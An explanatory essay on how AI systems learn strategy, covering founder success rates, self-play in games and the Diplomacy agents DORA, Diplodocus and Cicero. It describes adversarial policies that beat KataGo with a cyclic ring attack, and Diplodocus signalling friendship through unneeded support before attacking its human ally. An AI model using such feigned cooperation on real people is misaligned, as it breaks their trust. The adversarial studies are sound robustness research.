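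Business provides more direct evidence, because some founders start several companies. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, asked whether founders who succeed once tend to succeed again. According to *Success Breeds Success in Startups*, an article in the management magazine strategy+business, they studied several thousand companies backed by venture capital between 1986 and 2003, and counted a company as successful if it went public or filed to do so. Lerner, a co-author of the study, reports in a summary, *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (2010), that, other things being equal, founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of success, compared with 20% for those who had failed before and 18% for first-time founders.

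If success were pure luck, a founder's record would predict nothing. But the three figures don't fit a model of fixed talent either. Suppose each founder has a constant probability of success *p*, which varies from founder to founder and averages 0.18. Writing E for the average over all founders, the chance that someone who succeeded once will succeed again is

E[*p*²] / E[*p*]

For this to equal 0.30, E[*p*²] must be 0.054. The chance of success after a failure is then

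(0.18 − 0.054) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.15

so founders who had failed should do worse than first-timers. In fact they did slightly better. They may have learned from the failure. It is also possible that investors gave a second chance only to those who seemed unlucky the first time, in which case the 20% describes a favourable selection of failed founders.

Such selection is hard to avoid, because most people never try again. *Serial Entrepreneurship* found that only 25% of almost 2.3 million small retail businesses in Texas had an owner who had started a business before. An earlier version of the venture-capital research, *Skill vs. Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (2006), found that experienced investors were better at picking first-time founders who would go on to start more companies. It also found that backing from these investors raised the chance of success only for founders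 who had not succeeded before.

Success can also lead to more success without any improvement in skill. Gompers and colleagues found that successful founders were persistently good at choosing the right industry and year to start a company, which looks like a strategic skill. But they attribute part of the later success to suppliers and customers committing more resources to founders they believe have this skill. A founder who was merely lucky in 1995 could have had the same advantage in 1999. The twelve-point gap between 18% and 30% therefore combines the effects of skill and reputation, and the published rates don't separate them.

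How much chief executives affect their firms' performance is disputed. Kahneman and Klein, citing the business scholar Phil Rosenzweig, remark that many celebrated strategic decisions owe more to luck than to genius, but that is a judgement about business books, not a measurement. One way to measure the effect is to calculate how much of the variation in firms' profits goes with who is in charge, but chief executives don't stay long enough for luck to average out. Suppose that all of them are equally good, that each serves five years, and that yearly profit varies at random with variance *σ*². The average over one executive's tenure still has a variance of *σ*²/5, so 20% of the variation in profit will appear to depend on who was in charge. An estimate of 20% would therefore not be evidence that chief executives differ in skill.

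Executives can also get too much or too little credit for results. Boards tend to dismiss a chief executive after bad years, and results often recover from bad years anyway, so the successor may get credit for a recovery they didn't cause. A good decision to enter a market may produce profits only after the person who made it has retired.

### Getting more from each episode

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways people can learn from history when they have few examples. The first is to experience a rare event more richly, by collecting many observations and interpretations of it. After a failed market entry, the firm could ask its salespeople, its customers and a former manager of the rival what went wrong, and take their disagreements seriously instead of settling on one story. The second is to simulate experience, which includes learning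 from events that nearly happened and from histories that might have happened.

March and colleagues warn that these methods do not guarantee valid knowledge or better performance. Near-events are especially easy to misread. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations find it harder to learn from near-misses, in which luck helped avert a failure, than from obvious failures. For example, if a rival's exclusive contract with the largest supermarket chain falls through at the last minute, the firm may conclude that its own position was safe.

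Klein's premortem is a quick way to simulate experience. A team describes its plan, imagines that the plan has ended in disaster, and spends two minutes writing down the reasons. The method rests on evidence that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. It draws out doubts that people already have but keep to themselves, though it can't show whether those doubts are correct.

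Case studies and history let people learn from other people's experience. A business student can discuss more market entries in a term than a director will face in a career. But cases are often chosen for their spectacular results, and the student usually knows that something decisive is about to happen. In Hogarth's terms, the classroom offers a biased sample of the situations the student will later face.

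An apprentice can acquire knowledge that the master has never put into words. In research that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses in intensive care could detect dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Interviewers asked them about specific incidents and identified the cues they used, some of which weren't in the medical literature. Researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme. Blood tests showed which of the nurses' suspicions were right. Someone who learns strategy from a famous chief executive has no such check, and may pick up the executive's false beliefs along with the skill.

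Advice can save a beginner from serious mistakes. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and computer models had ten lives to learn an unfamiliar video game, and some first received written advice from an earlier player. Across ten games, the advice helped both people and models learn faster by reducing risky moves and leading them to important discoveries sooner. However, these players could check the advice within a few lives, while a director may wait years to find out whether a mentor was right.

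Strategists can get feedback sooner by making short-term forecasts and scoring them. A director could record an 80% chance that the rival will cut prices within three months. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and hers would be (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the rival cuts prices and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Four such forecasts a month would give her 240 scores in five years, compared with one verdict on the market entry. The scores would show whether she understands the rival, which she needs to do to plan well. They would not show whether entering was better than waiting, and she could improve her average by choosing easy questions.

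### Learning the value of a position

Organisations can also learn something like the value function that reinforcement learning uses to credit decisions before the final result arrives. *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths* (Denrell, Fang and Levinthal, 2004) models how an organisation could do this when the reward comes only at the end. The simulated organisation has ten yes-or-no policies, and only one of the 1,024 possible combinations earns a reward. Each episode starts from a random combination and ends when the organisation finds the rewarded one. In each period, the organisation changes one policy or none.

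The organisation keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the value of taking action *a* in position *s*, and updates it after every move:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*R* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *R* is any immediate reward, *s*′ is the new position, and *a*′ is the action that currently looks best from there. The learning rate *α* is 0.2, and *γ*, which sets how much credit a move gets for the position it leads to, is 0.9. All estimates start at zero, so the first search is random and takes more than 1,000 periods on average. If the reward is 1, the value of the move that reaches the solution rises from 0 to 0.2. When a later search reaches the position just before that move, the value of the step leading there rises to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036, although that step brings no immediate reward. Credit spreads backwards from the solution in this way, one step at a time.

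After 100 episodes, this organisation needed about 22 periods to find the solution, compared with about 192 for one that learned only from immediate rewards (*γ* = 0). Much of the gain came between the fifth and twentieth episodes, and this organisation never learned more than a small part of the map. When it had any information to act on, 92% of its moves brought it closer to the solution.

When Denrell and colleagues rewarded the last thirty moves instead of one, search time fell quickly at first but levelled off at a longer time, because the organisation had made a routine out of mostly random wandering. A firm makes the same mistake when it copies everything it did before its one great success. Replacing staff with newcomers who had no beliefs about good moves also hurt performance, especially near the solution, because each person's knowledge was useful only if the next person knew how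 to continue.

Even the early gains took up to twenty completed episodes. If each episode were a market entry that took five years, completing twenty in a row would take 100 years. The model also includes no competitor whose actions could change the solution.

### Does the human example carry over to machines?

Animals sometimes learn complex tasks after a single experience, according to *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, while many laboratory studies that offer an animal just two choices have found only slow or incomplete learning. The number of episodes needed therefore depends on the task and on what the learner brings to it, and there is no general law that learning strategy takes millions. Language models start reinforcement learning with access to much of what people have written about strategy, because their training text includes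 memoirs, military histories and business cases. Romasanta and colleagues got almost uniform advice from several models, which suggests that reading is not enough to make a model a good strategist, just as it is not enough for business students.

The mice are also a reason for caution, because a labyrinth of tunnels resembles the burrows their ancestors lived in. People may have a similar advantage at strategy if evolution equipped them to judge intentions, form alliances and detect deception. Even without inborn knowledge, a new director has had decades of practice at bargaining and office politics, much of it with quick feedback. Counting only her three companies therefore understates how many episodes she learned from. An AI system without this background might need far more explicit training. But if human skill comes mainly from everyday bargaining, which has short horizons, developers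 may be able to give AI systems that practice without waiting five years for results.

Human strategists may also be less skilled than their reputations suggest. If so, they are weak evidence that anyone can learn strategy from a few episodes, which supports the argument for a lag. But premise 1 compares AI systems with capable human groups, so a lower estimate of those groups' skill also lowers the standard a system has to meet.

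Even without deep insight, machines can outperform people in unpredictable settings. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgements with mechanical methods such as statistical formulas. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and worse in 8. Formulas are better at finding weak regularities and apply them consistently, whereas a person may judge the same case differently on two occasions. But building a formula requires a measurable result, enough similar cases and stable conditions. Lenders have all three for personal loans, where algorithms have largely replaced loan officers. Companies deciding whether to enter a market lack both enough similar cases and stable conditions.

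## When does self-play produce strategic skill?

A company will never enter enough similar markets for anyone to fit a formula to the results, but in a game a computer can generate millions of new cases through self-play, in which a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play programs have beaten the best humans at chess, Go, poker and Stratego, all of which reward planning against an opponent who responds. These programs are the best evidence that a machine can learn something like strategic competence from feedback, so it matters which features of these games are missing from markets and wars.

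### The self-play loop

In the online game Generals.io, two players spread their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's general, seeing only the squares near their own. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program for this game with a very simple version of self-play (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The program starts with random settings and repeats four steps.

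1. The current program plays both sides of a large batch of games in a simulator.
2. The rules determine the winner of each game, who receives +1, while the loser receives −1.
3. The training procedure estimates whether each move left the player better or worse off than the program's value function had predicted, and makes the better moves more probable and the worse ones less so.
4. The updated program takes over both sides, and the next batch begins.

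In self-play, the game's rules provide a verifiable reward, and a copy of the system provides an opponent of matching strength. A novice who plays only grandmasters loses every game and gets no information from the results. Against an equal, each win or loss conveys a full bit of information, even as both sides improve.

An equal opponent doesn't help if neither side can finish the game. Two random players on a full-sized map almost never find each other's general, so Straka and colleagues started training with the generals two to six steps apart and increased the distance in stages to at least 17. They gave no rewards for intermediate gains such as territory. In a separate comparison, such rewards gave a lead of 150 Elo points after a day of training (enough to win about 70% of games), but only 90 after two days.

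The finished program came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Why copies can go round in circles

A program trained by self-play can keep beating its previous version without getting better overall. Suppose it learns rock-paper-scissors by always switching to whatever beats its current version. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again, so the fourth is no better than the first even though each version beats the one before it.

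Averaging solves this problem. After 300 versions, the program has used each move 100 times. A player who picks one of these versions at random before each round plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and no opponent can beat that mixture on average. If both players use it, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. An older method, fictitious play, builds averaging into training by having each new version learn to beat the average of all earlier ones.

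Exploitability measures how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the average amount a player could gain by switching to a perfect reply. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth 1 and both players always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 1. If both players choose each move with equal probability, it is 0.

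### The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a learner can reach equilibrium by keeping its regret low. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round, given what the opponent did.

Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's payoff when the players use strategies *x* and *y*, so the second player's payoff is −*u*(*x*, *y*). Let *v* be the first player's average payoff over all the rounds, and let *x̄* and *ȳ* be the two players' average strategies. If each player's average regret is at most *ε*, then

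max_*x* *u*(*x*, *ȳ*) ≤ *v* + *ε*  and  min_*y* *u*(*x̄*, *y*) ≥ *v* − *ε*

The second inequality holds for every strategy *y*, including *ȳ*, so the first player earns at least *v* − *ε* when both use their average strategies. The first inequality implies that no other strategy would earn that player more than *v* + *ε*. The first player can therefore gain at most 2*ε* by switching. The same argument applies to the second player, so the average strategies form a 2*ε*-equilibrium.

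The first player's average strategy also earns at least *v* − *ε* against any opponent, including opponents it has never faced and those who have studied it. The poker program Libratus demonstrated this in 2017. Its developers gave the professionals a log of every hand it had held that day, and the professionals still lost, according to an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

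Equilibrium play protects a player but doesn't exploit a weak opponent. Against someone who always chooses rock, playing rock, paper and scissors equally often breaks even on average, while paper would win every round. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a similar choice by Obscuro, a program that plays a version of chess with hidden pieces. Obscuro may gamble on a move that wins at least half the time against anyone, even when a safer move would probably beat a weak player. A coffee-machine firm that knew its rival's bad habits would want to exploit them.

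### Three players and shared interests

Suppose three coffee-machine makers each choose between two capsule formats every year. If one firm chooses differently from the other two, it pays each of them a million. When all three flip coins, they are at an equilibrium because none can gain by changing alone, and each breaks even on average. But if two of them secretly agree always to choose the first format, the third firm, still flipping a coin, is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of a million a year. The payments still sum to zero, but with three players an equilibrium strategy no longer protects against opponents who act together.

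When players share interests, low regret may not even lead to equilibrium. Suppose two firms each earn two million if both choose the first format, one million if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. They alternate between the formats in step and average 1.5 million each. Given the other firm's choices, a firm would have averaged one million by always choosing the first format and half a million by always choosing the second, so neither has any regret. Yet each firm's average strategy is to choose either format at random with equal probability. If both firms used that strategy independently, each would average only 0.75 million. Either could then raise its average to one million by always choosing the first format, so the average strategies are not an equilibrium.

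Copies can also settle on conventions that other agents don't share. One pair of firms might always choose the first format, while a separately trained pair might always choose the second. Firms do well with their own partner but earn nothing when matched with a firm from the other pair.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses the Ultimatum game to show how training only against copies of itself affects a program's dealings with people. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The optimal response is to accept any positive offer, but people often refuse offers they find unfair. A program that has played only copies of itself may therefore make offers that people reject. The same problem arises in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances.

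In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if they cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. Dharna and colleagues describe experiments in which agents that learned independently kept betraying each other. When each agent accounted for how its moves would change what the other learned, the agents discovered tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and retaliates only after a betrayal.

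Self-play can still work without the guarantee. The poker program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables, although poker's rules forbid collusion, which removes much of the danger.

### From backgammon to Stratego

| System | Game | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (early 1990s) | Backgammon | Up to 1.5 million games | Played close to the level of the best humans |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi, Go | 44 million games for chess | Won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against a leading chess program |
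| Libratus (2017) | Two-player poker | Millions of processor-core hours | Beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player poker | Eight days on one server | Beat professionals over 10,000 hands |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | Imitation of human games, then 44 days of league play | Ranked above 99.8% of active human players |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | Ten months, or some 45,000 years of play | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
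| DeepNash (2022) | Stratego | About five billion games | Reached the top three on a major online platform |
| Ataraxos (2025) | Stratego | 163 million games in a week | Beat the most decorated human player 15–1, with four draws |

These systems dealt with cycling in different ways. The poker programs kept regret low at each decision and averaged their strategies. AlphaStar's developers built a league of opponents, some of which trained to find weaknesses in the main players. Straka and colleagues averaged their program's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. After the first few thousand rounds, the averaged program was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version, but its lead shrank to 32 points by the end of the test.

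OpenAI Five's victory over the Dota 2 champions, OG, is weaker evidence of long-range planning than it appears. Early in training, OpenAI discounted future rewards so that their weight halved in less than a minute of play. It later lengthened this half-life to about five minutes, but games lasted about 45 minutes, so a win 40 minutes away kept only 1/256 of its weight. The system also received frequent rewards for gains that its designers had chosen. It may mainly have learned to build up advantages over the next few minutes, which is a good way to win in Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the training and the match.

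Stratego is a harder test of long-horizon planning. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to find and capture the opponent's flag. In 2022, DeepMind, which built the Stratego program DeepNash, wrote that AlphaZero's methods didn't transfer easily to Stratego because of the hidden pieces, and that poker methods didn't because games often last hundreds of moves. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that overcame both problems. Its training cost a few thousand dollars and used about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash's. The training made large changes early and smaller ones later, which reduced the cycling.

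Choosing an opening arrangement in Stratego resembles deciding to enter a market, because a player commits once and the consequences emerge over the rest of the game. Training games averaged almost 1,300 moves across both players. Ataraxos learned good arrangements from the final results alone, despite the noise from later moves, because it could average over 163 million games. This suggests that a long horizon is a much smaller obstacle than a shortage of episodes. Even if training became another thirty times more efficient, it would still take more than five million games, far beyond any firm's experience.

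### How weak programs beat KataGo

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so a Go program with low enough regret would be nearly impossible to exploit. But nobody can check every strategy in a game with about 10¹⁷² positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

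The first adversary beat KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This cyclic attack won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

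The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. But the adversary loses even to human amateurs, so professionals would easily beat it. The rock-paper-scissors cycle therefore reappears at a superhuman level, although some researchers had expected such cycles to fade as players improved.

KataGo's developer added cyclic positions to its training, after which it could reliably defend against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries. One used a different attack and won 91% of games at a moderate search setting. Another used a new cyclic attack and won 56% against a stronger KataGo with much more search. They also trained a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at the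 highest search setting tested.

A third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and the new program lost 78% of games to a cyclic attack. *ResTNet* (2024) combines the two types of network and reports a large drop in the attack's average success rate, from 70.44%. Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only opponents with the same weakness may never lose because of it.

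These results date from 2024. KataGo's training site reports that it switched to transformer networks in August 2026 and has now generated more than 106 million training games. Its published ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they can't show whether an outside opponent could still beat it with a cyclic attack.

An opponent in a real conflict wouldn't get a million practice games against a frozen copy of the system, but human experts have learned the cyclic attack and used it without a computer's help, so one thorough search could expose a weakness that many people then exploit. Ataraxos faced a much milder test, in which Pim Niemeijer had 20 games over three weeks to find a weakness. He knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he earned extra money for wins and draws. His failure shows that Ataraxos is very strong against people, but a trained adversary might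 still find a weakness.

### Do business and war meet the same conditions?

Self-play has worked in games with hidden information, bluffing, chance or a thousand moves, so none of these features explains why machines can't simply learn strategy this way. The successes shared five conditions: known rules, an exact simulator that takes little compute to run, a clear winner, millions of episodes and a fixed set of moves.

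A firm knows the law and its contracts, but a rival can lobby for a new safety standard during the contest. In war, a neutral country may join or an army may introduce a weapon its enemy didn't know about. A program can learn to cope with changing rules if its training includes the changes, but someone has to anticipate them well enough to write them into the simulator.

Sokota and colleagues limit their claim of practical use to problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. For Generals.io, Straka and colleagues built a simulator that can advance more than 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor. When they replayed 10,000 real games in it, every square matched the original on every turn. No simulator could reproduce every sale from 10,000 real market entries, because those sales depended on what shoppers and managers were thinking. Similarly, military simulators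 can predict how far a missile will fly much more accurately than whether a government will surrender.

Profit gives business a clear score, but a firm still has to decide whether to measure it after one year or ten. The larger problem is that business isn't zero-sum, since rival firms can both profit from a growing market or both lose in a price war. Armed conflict sometimes ends in surrender, but it can also ruin both sides, and allies must decide how much to trust each other. Self-play's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games therefore doesn't apply in these settings, and copies of the system may be poor substitutes for real rivals.

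Real firms and armies can't supply millions of training episodes. An approximate simulator could, but a program trained in one may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and more episodes would only improve its performance in the simulator.

A player in Generals.io has at most 4,761 possible moves, while a business has no fixed list. A coffee-machine maker, for example, can invent a product, buy a rival's supplier or hire away the rival's best salesperson. Language models can propose such moves in ordinary sentences, so developers no longer need to list them all in advance. But the simulator would still have to compute the effect of each move, so handling open-ended moves is mostly another problem of building an accurate simulator.

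Some parts of business and war come much closer to meeting the conditions. An advertising auction has fixed rules and quick results, and an aerial dogfight obeys well-understood physics. Hacking may come closest, because a copy of a computer network can run the same software as the original, a program can check whether an intruder got in, and developers can reset the network as often as they like. Self-play could produce excellent hackers long before it produces good generals or chief executives. But even a perfect copy of a network leaves out the people who notice the intrusion and decide how to respond.

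## What did Cicero and its successors learn from Diplomacy?

Success in the board game Diplomacy depends on dealing with other people, but the game still has exact rules, a clear score and a simulator that takes little compute. Players need help from their rivals, as firms and governments often do. If machines can learn to play it well among people, then strategy can be trained without the guarantee that zero-sum games provide.

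Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. Each turn begins with private conversations in which players can promise anything, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises. Everyone then writes orders for their own units in secret, and all the orders take effect at once, without dice.

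All units are equally strong, so an Austrian army can't dislodge a Turkish army from a province by itself. It can if a neighbouring Russian army supports the attack, but the Russian player must write an order that matches the Austrian move exactly. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the designers made sure nobody could win without help from other players. Yet only one player can win, so allies always have a reason to break their alliance eventually.

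If nobody reaches 18 centres, researchers usually divide the score in proportion to the square of the number of centres each player holds. Seven equally good players would average 1/7, or 14.3%. Many experiments use a variant called no-press Diplomacy, which forbids conversation, so players can signal their intentions only through their moves.

### Self-play without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA at Facebook's AI laboratory without using any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, too many to compare. DORA therefore used one network to propose promising orders and another to estimate each player's final score. On each turn of self-play, it computed an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders and used the result to improve both networks.

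In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, who had been free to practise against it first. After a correction for luck, its average was 78%. But an adversary trained to beat DORA won 86% of games against its least exploitable version, so DORA had hidden weaknesses like KataGo's.

In the seven-player game, by contrast, one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, scored 11.0%, below an equal share. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA a second time from a different random start. One version scored only 7.5% against six copies of the other, and only 3.2% when the roles were reversed.

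Incompatible conventions would explain these results, as with the pairs of firms that settled on different capsule formats. If copies of DORA always attack a neighbour from the north, an outsider who expects an attack from the south will write orders that don't match, and the attack will fail.

Self-play can make an agent weaker among agents that imitate people, even if it was first trained on human games. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent called DipNet to imitate players in more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further through self-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that self-play made DipNet stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

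### Planning that stays close to human play

Human-regularised planning keeps an agent from drifting away from human conventions while it looks for better moves. It uses an imitation policy *τ*, a network that estimates how likely a human player would be to choose each action. If *Q*(*a*) is the final score the agent expects after action *a*, it chooses that action with probability

*π*(*a*) ∝ *τ*(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*)

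where ∝ means that the values are scaled to add up to 1. This policy maximises the expected score minus *λ* times a standard measure of how far the policy departs from *τ*. With a large *λ* the agent plays much as people do, and with a small one it mostly pursues the score.

Suppose Austria can keep a promise to Italy, as people do 90% of the time in this position, or attack. Keeping the promise leads to an expected score of 0.20, and attacking to 0.25. With *λ* = 0.1, the two weights are

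0.9 × e² ≈ 6.65  and  0.1 × e^2.5 ≈ 1.22

so the predicted chance of an attack is 1.22/7.87, or about 15%. With *λ* = 0.01, it is about 94%. The same formula therefore describes a player who usually follows custom and one who breaks a promise for a modest gain.

The value of attacking also depends on what Italy does, and Italy's best move depends on Austria's. The algorithm therefore computes each player's policy against its current predictions for the others, repeats this many times, and averages the results.

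Bakhtin and colleagues used this method in an agent, Diplodocus, both for self-play and for choosing moves. Diplodocus modelled the other players with a range of *λ* values from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the opening turn it chose its own orders with *λ* = 0.0001. At that setting, a move a million times rarer than the usual one becomes equally likely if its expected score is just 0.0014 higher. Diplodocus could therefore predict humanlike play from the other players while choosing unusual moves itself, provided its network proposed them.

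Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one agent, and the humans didn't know which player was the agent. The two versions of Diplodocus differed in how strongly self-play kept them close to human behaviour, and two other agents served as comparisons. Each of the four agents played 50 games.

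| Agent | Use of human games in training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against an imitation of human players | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The scores have standard errors of three or four percentage points, so they don't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best humans or BRBot. The gap between DORA and the other agents is much clearer. DORA's method had beaten top players in the two-player game, but it produced only an average player in these games with people.

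### How Cicero plans and talks

Later in 2022 the laboratory, by then called Meta AI, presented Cicero, which plays the full game, including the conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with separate parts for planning and talking. During each negotiation period, Cicero repeats roughly these steps.

1. A planner predicts every other player's orders from the board and from Cicero's conversation with that player, using human-regularised planning.
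2. The planner chooses the orders for Cicero that do best against those predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit what it has said.
3. For the player it is talking to, Cicero picks the orders that would help it most, among those the player might plausibly accept.
4. These two sets of orders form an *intent*, and a language model writes a message that fits it. If the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the message may ask Italy for support there.
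5. Filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent, or would lower Cicero's expected score if sent.

Cicero recalculates its intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the period it submits its latest orders. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and moves its forces away. If England answers angrily, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. If England agrees only on condition that Cicero leave two provinces exposed, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place.

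Cicero's planner predicts whether another player will keep their word from how people usually act after similar conversations and whether that player would gain by breaking it. Cicero has no separate lie detector.

Bakhtin and colleagues had records of 125,261 online games, including 12.9 million messages. They took a language model already trained on internet text and trained it to imitate these messages. A second model labelled each message with the orders it implied, so that the language model could learn how words relate to plans. Because people often lie in Diplomacy, they trained the second model only on exchanges that appeared truthful. Most of the filters used to catch nonsensical messages were trained to distinguish human messages from corrupted or machine-written ones.

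Cicero learned its value function through self-play that was kept close to human behaviour. Simulating conversations would have taken too much computation, so self-play included none. It used a model of how human players coordinate their orders, which already reflects the effects of their conversations. Cicero learned the value of positions from game results but learned to talk by imitation. Training never rewarded messages for helping Cicero win, although the last filter screened them by their expected effect on the score.

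Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It averaged a score of 25.8%, came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one. Bakhtin and colleagues note that its score was more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents. That comparison slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because the scores in each game add up to 100%, so if one player averages 25.8%, the other six must average 12.4%. Cicero's result was still excellent, at 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

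### Did Cicero plan far ahead, or win by talking?

Boaz Barak has objected that Cicero's planner looks no further ahead than AlphaZero's, and it in fact searches less deeply. AlphaZero explores sequences of moves, whereas Cicero works out the results of a single turn and then relies on its value function. Because that function has learned from self-play how positions tend to develop, Cicero can still favour giving up a province now for a stronger position later, without tracing every step in between.

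The objection is stronger for trust. Cicero's value function doesn't account for conversations, so two positions with the same board and recent moves have the same value whatever the players have promised each other. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered only how dialogue affected the current turn's orders, not how it would affect relationships over the rest of the game. A human player may give up a short-term gain to keep a promise in 1902 so that they have a loyal ally in 1906. Cicero might do the same because its play was modeled on people's, or because keeping the promise also improved its position on the board, but it didn't plan to earn the ally's loyalty.

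Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the effects of Cicero's tactics from those of its communication. They ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero controlled all seven powers. Four copies in each game played silently. The other three could send normal messages, messages restricted to game actions, or random messages from old games. Copies using the best kind of communication gained only 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random messages, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, copies playing France gained 2.8 more centres than those playing Russia.

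Copies of Cicero share a planner and a model of human habits, so they can often predict each other's moves without exchanging messages. Talk could matter more among people, so Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran two dozen games between humans and Cicero, totaling more than 200 hours of human play. They recorded players' intended orders before the conversations, what each message proposed, and the final orders. If England persuades Germany to move into Sweden, for example, that move appears in Germany's final orders but not in its intended ones. They also asked players to mark lies and to say who they thought was an AI.

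Cicero won nearly every game, even against top players, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the humans. Players could reliably identify it. None had exposed it in the 2022 league, but there they were not told that a particular game included an AI, and they had little time to talk. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relied on strong tactics rather than the alliance-building of top human players. Its victories are therefore better evidence that machines can learn to coordinate moves with people than that they can learn to win people's trust.

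### Unusual strategies from self-play

Although they learned from human data, these agents also found strategies that people don't usually play. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, described some surprising examples to Dharna and colleagues. People usually play Germany mainly with armies, but Diplodocus built fleets to attack Scandinavia and left its border with France weak. Most French players didn't attack, because a Germany with so many fleets didn't seem to threaten them. In another game, Diplodocus as England gave up its entire homeland, later recaptured it, and finished in an extremely strong position.

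Diplodocus also learned to signal without words. Playing Italy, it moved into a home province of Zijlstra's Austria, then repeatedly supported his units when they needed no help. He took this as an offer of friendship and left himself exposed, and Diplodocus attacked at once. The imitation policy lets an agent predict that a person will respond to such gestures, and through self-play it can learn to exploit that response.

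Zijlstra says he now seeks safe areas such as Scandinavia more aggressively instead of always defending his home centres, and that this helped him match Diplodocus for much of one tournament. He still avoids Diplodocus's German opening because it stakes the whole game on one alliance. He may be right to avoid it if he wants reliable results, but training an agent only on average score gives it no incentive to do the same. A firm that can afford only one failed market entry has a similar reason to be cautious.

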